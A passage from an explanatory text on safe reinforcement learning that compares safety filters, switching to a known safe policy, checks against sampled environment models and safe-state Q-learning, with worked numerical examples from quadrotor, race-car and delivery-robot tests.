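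The ten policies trained with the large penalty did as well as the filters on the vehicle's safety test. They had no violations in a total of 10,000 episodes, which puts their average violation rate below about 0.03%. But the method doesn't guarantee this, and it produced a few violations on the quadrotor. The filter's guarantee holds for any task policy, even an untrained one. It assumes exactly known, deterministic dynamics, sufficiently frequent control, and a starting state from which the backup policy can escape. All the tests were in simulation, where the dynamics are known.

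### Switching to a known safe policy

When harm accumulates over a run, a filter can keep an account of it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a policy that is safe but performs poorly, for example one trained cautiously in a simulator. At each step, their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learning agent act only if

$$\text{cost so far} \;+\; \gamma^t\,Q_c(s,a) \;<\; d$$

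where $Q_c(s,a)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action $a$ and the safe policy takes over afterwards. Otherwise the safe policy acts. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, an agent that has spent 12 may take an action with an estimated future cost of 10. Once it has spent 17, an action with an estimate of 9 triggers the switch.

The algorithm is pessimistic because it uses a learned model of the environment and adds a penalty to the cost wherever that model is uncertain. The safe policy therefore takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations. The agent trains inside the same model. Each training run ends when the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid the switch whenever it can earn more by itself.

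Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The average reward lost per episode relative to the best feasible policy also shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes random noise of a known form, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change, correctly calibrated uncertainty, and a starting policy that is safe under every plausible version of the environment. The implementation measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, and this measure is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

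In simulation, SOOPER started from safe policies trained under altered dynamics and continued learning under the true ones. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, with five seeds each. It also worked on a task with camera images, and on one where the safe policy came from 2 million recorded transitions. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, it roughly doubled the safe policy's reward while staying within the limit, again with five seeds.

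The simulated costs are averages over 128 runs, which are useful for checking a limit on expected cost but give little information about rare accidents. Even if none of the 128 runs had an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as 2.3%. Wendl and colleagues say that limiting the probability of reaching particular states and learning without resets between episodes are open problems.

### Checking a policy against many possible environments

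Vignola and colleagues need no switch, because their algorithm checks a whole policy against many sampled environments before the agent uses it. The guarantee requires at least one sample to be close to the truth, and the tightening of the cost limit depends on how close. If the predictions of the best sample are off by at most $\zeta$, the budget shrinks by

$$\Delta = \zeta\,\sqrt{n_s}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

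where $n_s$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of the run, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of a step and $\sigma$ the size of the random noise.

For a run of 100 steps with one state variable, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the designer gives up $100{,}000\,\zeta$ units of budget, so keeping the loss to one unit requires a sample accurate to within 0.00001. The number of samples needed to find such a sample grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, so their experiments are stronger support for the method than the theorem is.

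On two simulated pendulum tasks with five seeds each, the algorithm stayed within its limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in at least one. The race car test used three seeds, with neural networks in place of the Gaussian processes that the proof covers.

The algorithm can also miss a better policy if reaching it requires passing through unsafe ones. The proof compares the result only with policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones.

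### Learning only from safe states

Lim and colleagues set a stricter goal, which is that the agent should never visit an unsafe state during training. It learns from a behaviour policy that stays within safe states but doesn't need to perform well. Their version of Q-learning replaces the highest next value with an average that favours the behaviour policy's usual actions:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,\tau \ln \sum_b \pi_b(b|s')\,e^{Q(s',b)/\tau}$$

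The final policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\pi_b(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added for every action, and $\tau$ sets how closely the agent follows $\pi_b$.

Suppose the behaviour policy takes a familiar action, with a value of 5, 99% of the time. The agent has never tried a second action and wrongly values it at 10. Ordinary Q-learning would use the 10. With $\tau = 5$, the average is about 5.1, and the final policy takes the unfamiliar action 2.7% of the time. With $\tau = 1$, it takes that action 60% of the time. The method therefore discourages unfamiliar actions without blocking them, and its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

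Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small standard problems, crossing a frozen lake and balancing a pole on a cart, with five seeds each. When the cart problem allowed only a few fixed actions, the method learned to balance the pole perfectly, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy estimated from data, it became too cautious and performed poorly.

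Safety during training is assumed here, since it depends entirely on the behaviour policy. For the cart, Lim and colleagues measured how far the pole tilted at a given level of reward, which suggests how cautious the policy is but doesn't show how often it fails.

### What a filter costs

All these methods need something that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't, such as a model, a safe fallback policy or safe data. They can run with little computation. Yun and colleagues trained the quadrotor's task policy with the filter in under 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds.

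The agent also has to train with the filter. When Yun and colleagues removed the quadrotor's filter after training, the share of safe episodes fell to zero because the policy had come to rely on the filter's corrections. When they added the filter only after training, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger. A designer should therefore keep the filter in place after training and test the policy and filter as one system.

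Learned filters introduce errors of their own. The filter for the four-legged robot makes smaller corrections when its networks give different estimates of the danger. At one level of disagreement, the correction is only half as large as the filter's estimate indicates it should be. This avoids large interventions based on poor predictions, but it makes the filter weakest in unfamiliar situations, where the robot may need it most. According to the same paper, the filter can push an action in the wrong direction if it relies on an inaccurate model of the robot.

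But a filter doesn't always reduce reward. Suppose the delivery robot gets a sensor that detects 80% of the obstructions that cause crashes on the shortcut and raises a false alarm on 5% of clear runs. The robot heads for the shortcut every time and takes the detour when the sensor reports an obstruction. Its crash probability falls to 0.021 and its expected reward rises to 9.08, more than any policy could earn without the sensor. The filter improves both because it adds information that the policy didn't have.

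The crash probability stays within the limit as long as the sensor detects at least 51% of obstructions. If dust reduces the detection rate to 40%, the crash probability rises to 0.061, which is over the limit. The operator can check the sensor by placing test obstacles on the shortcut. Five detections in a row are enough for 95% confidence that the limit still holds, provided that the test obstacles resemble the real ones and the shortcut is no more dangerous than before. Testing the whole system instead would take 59 deliveries without a crash.
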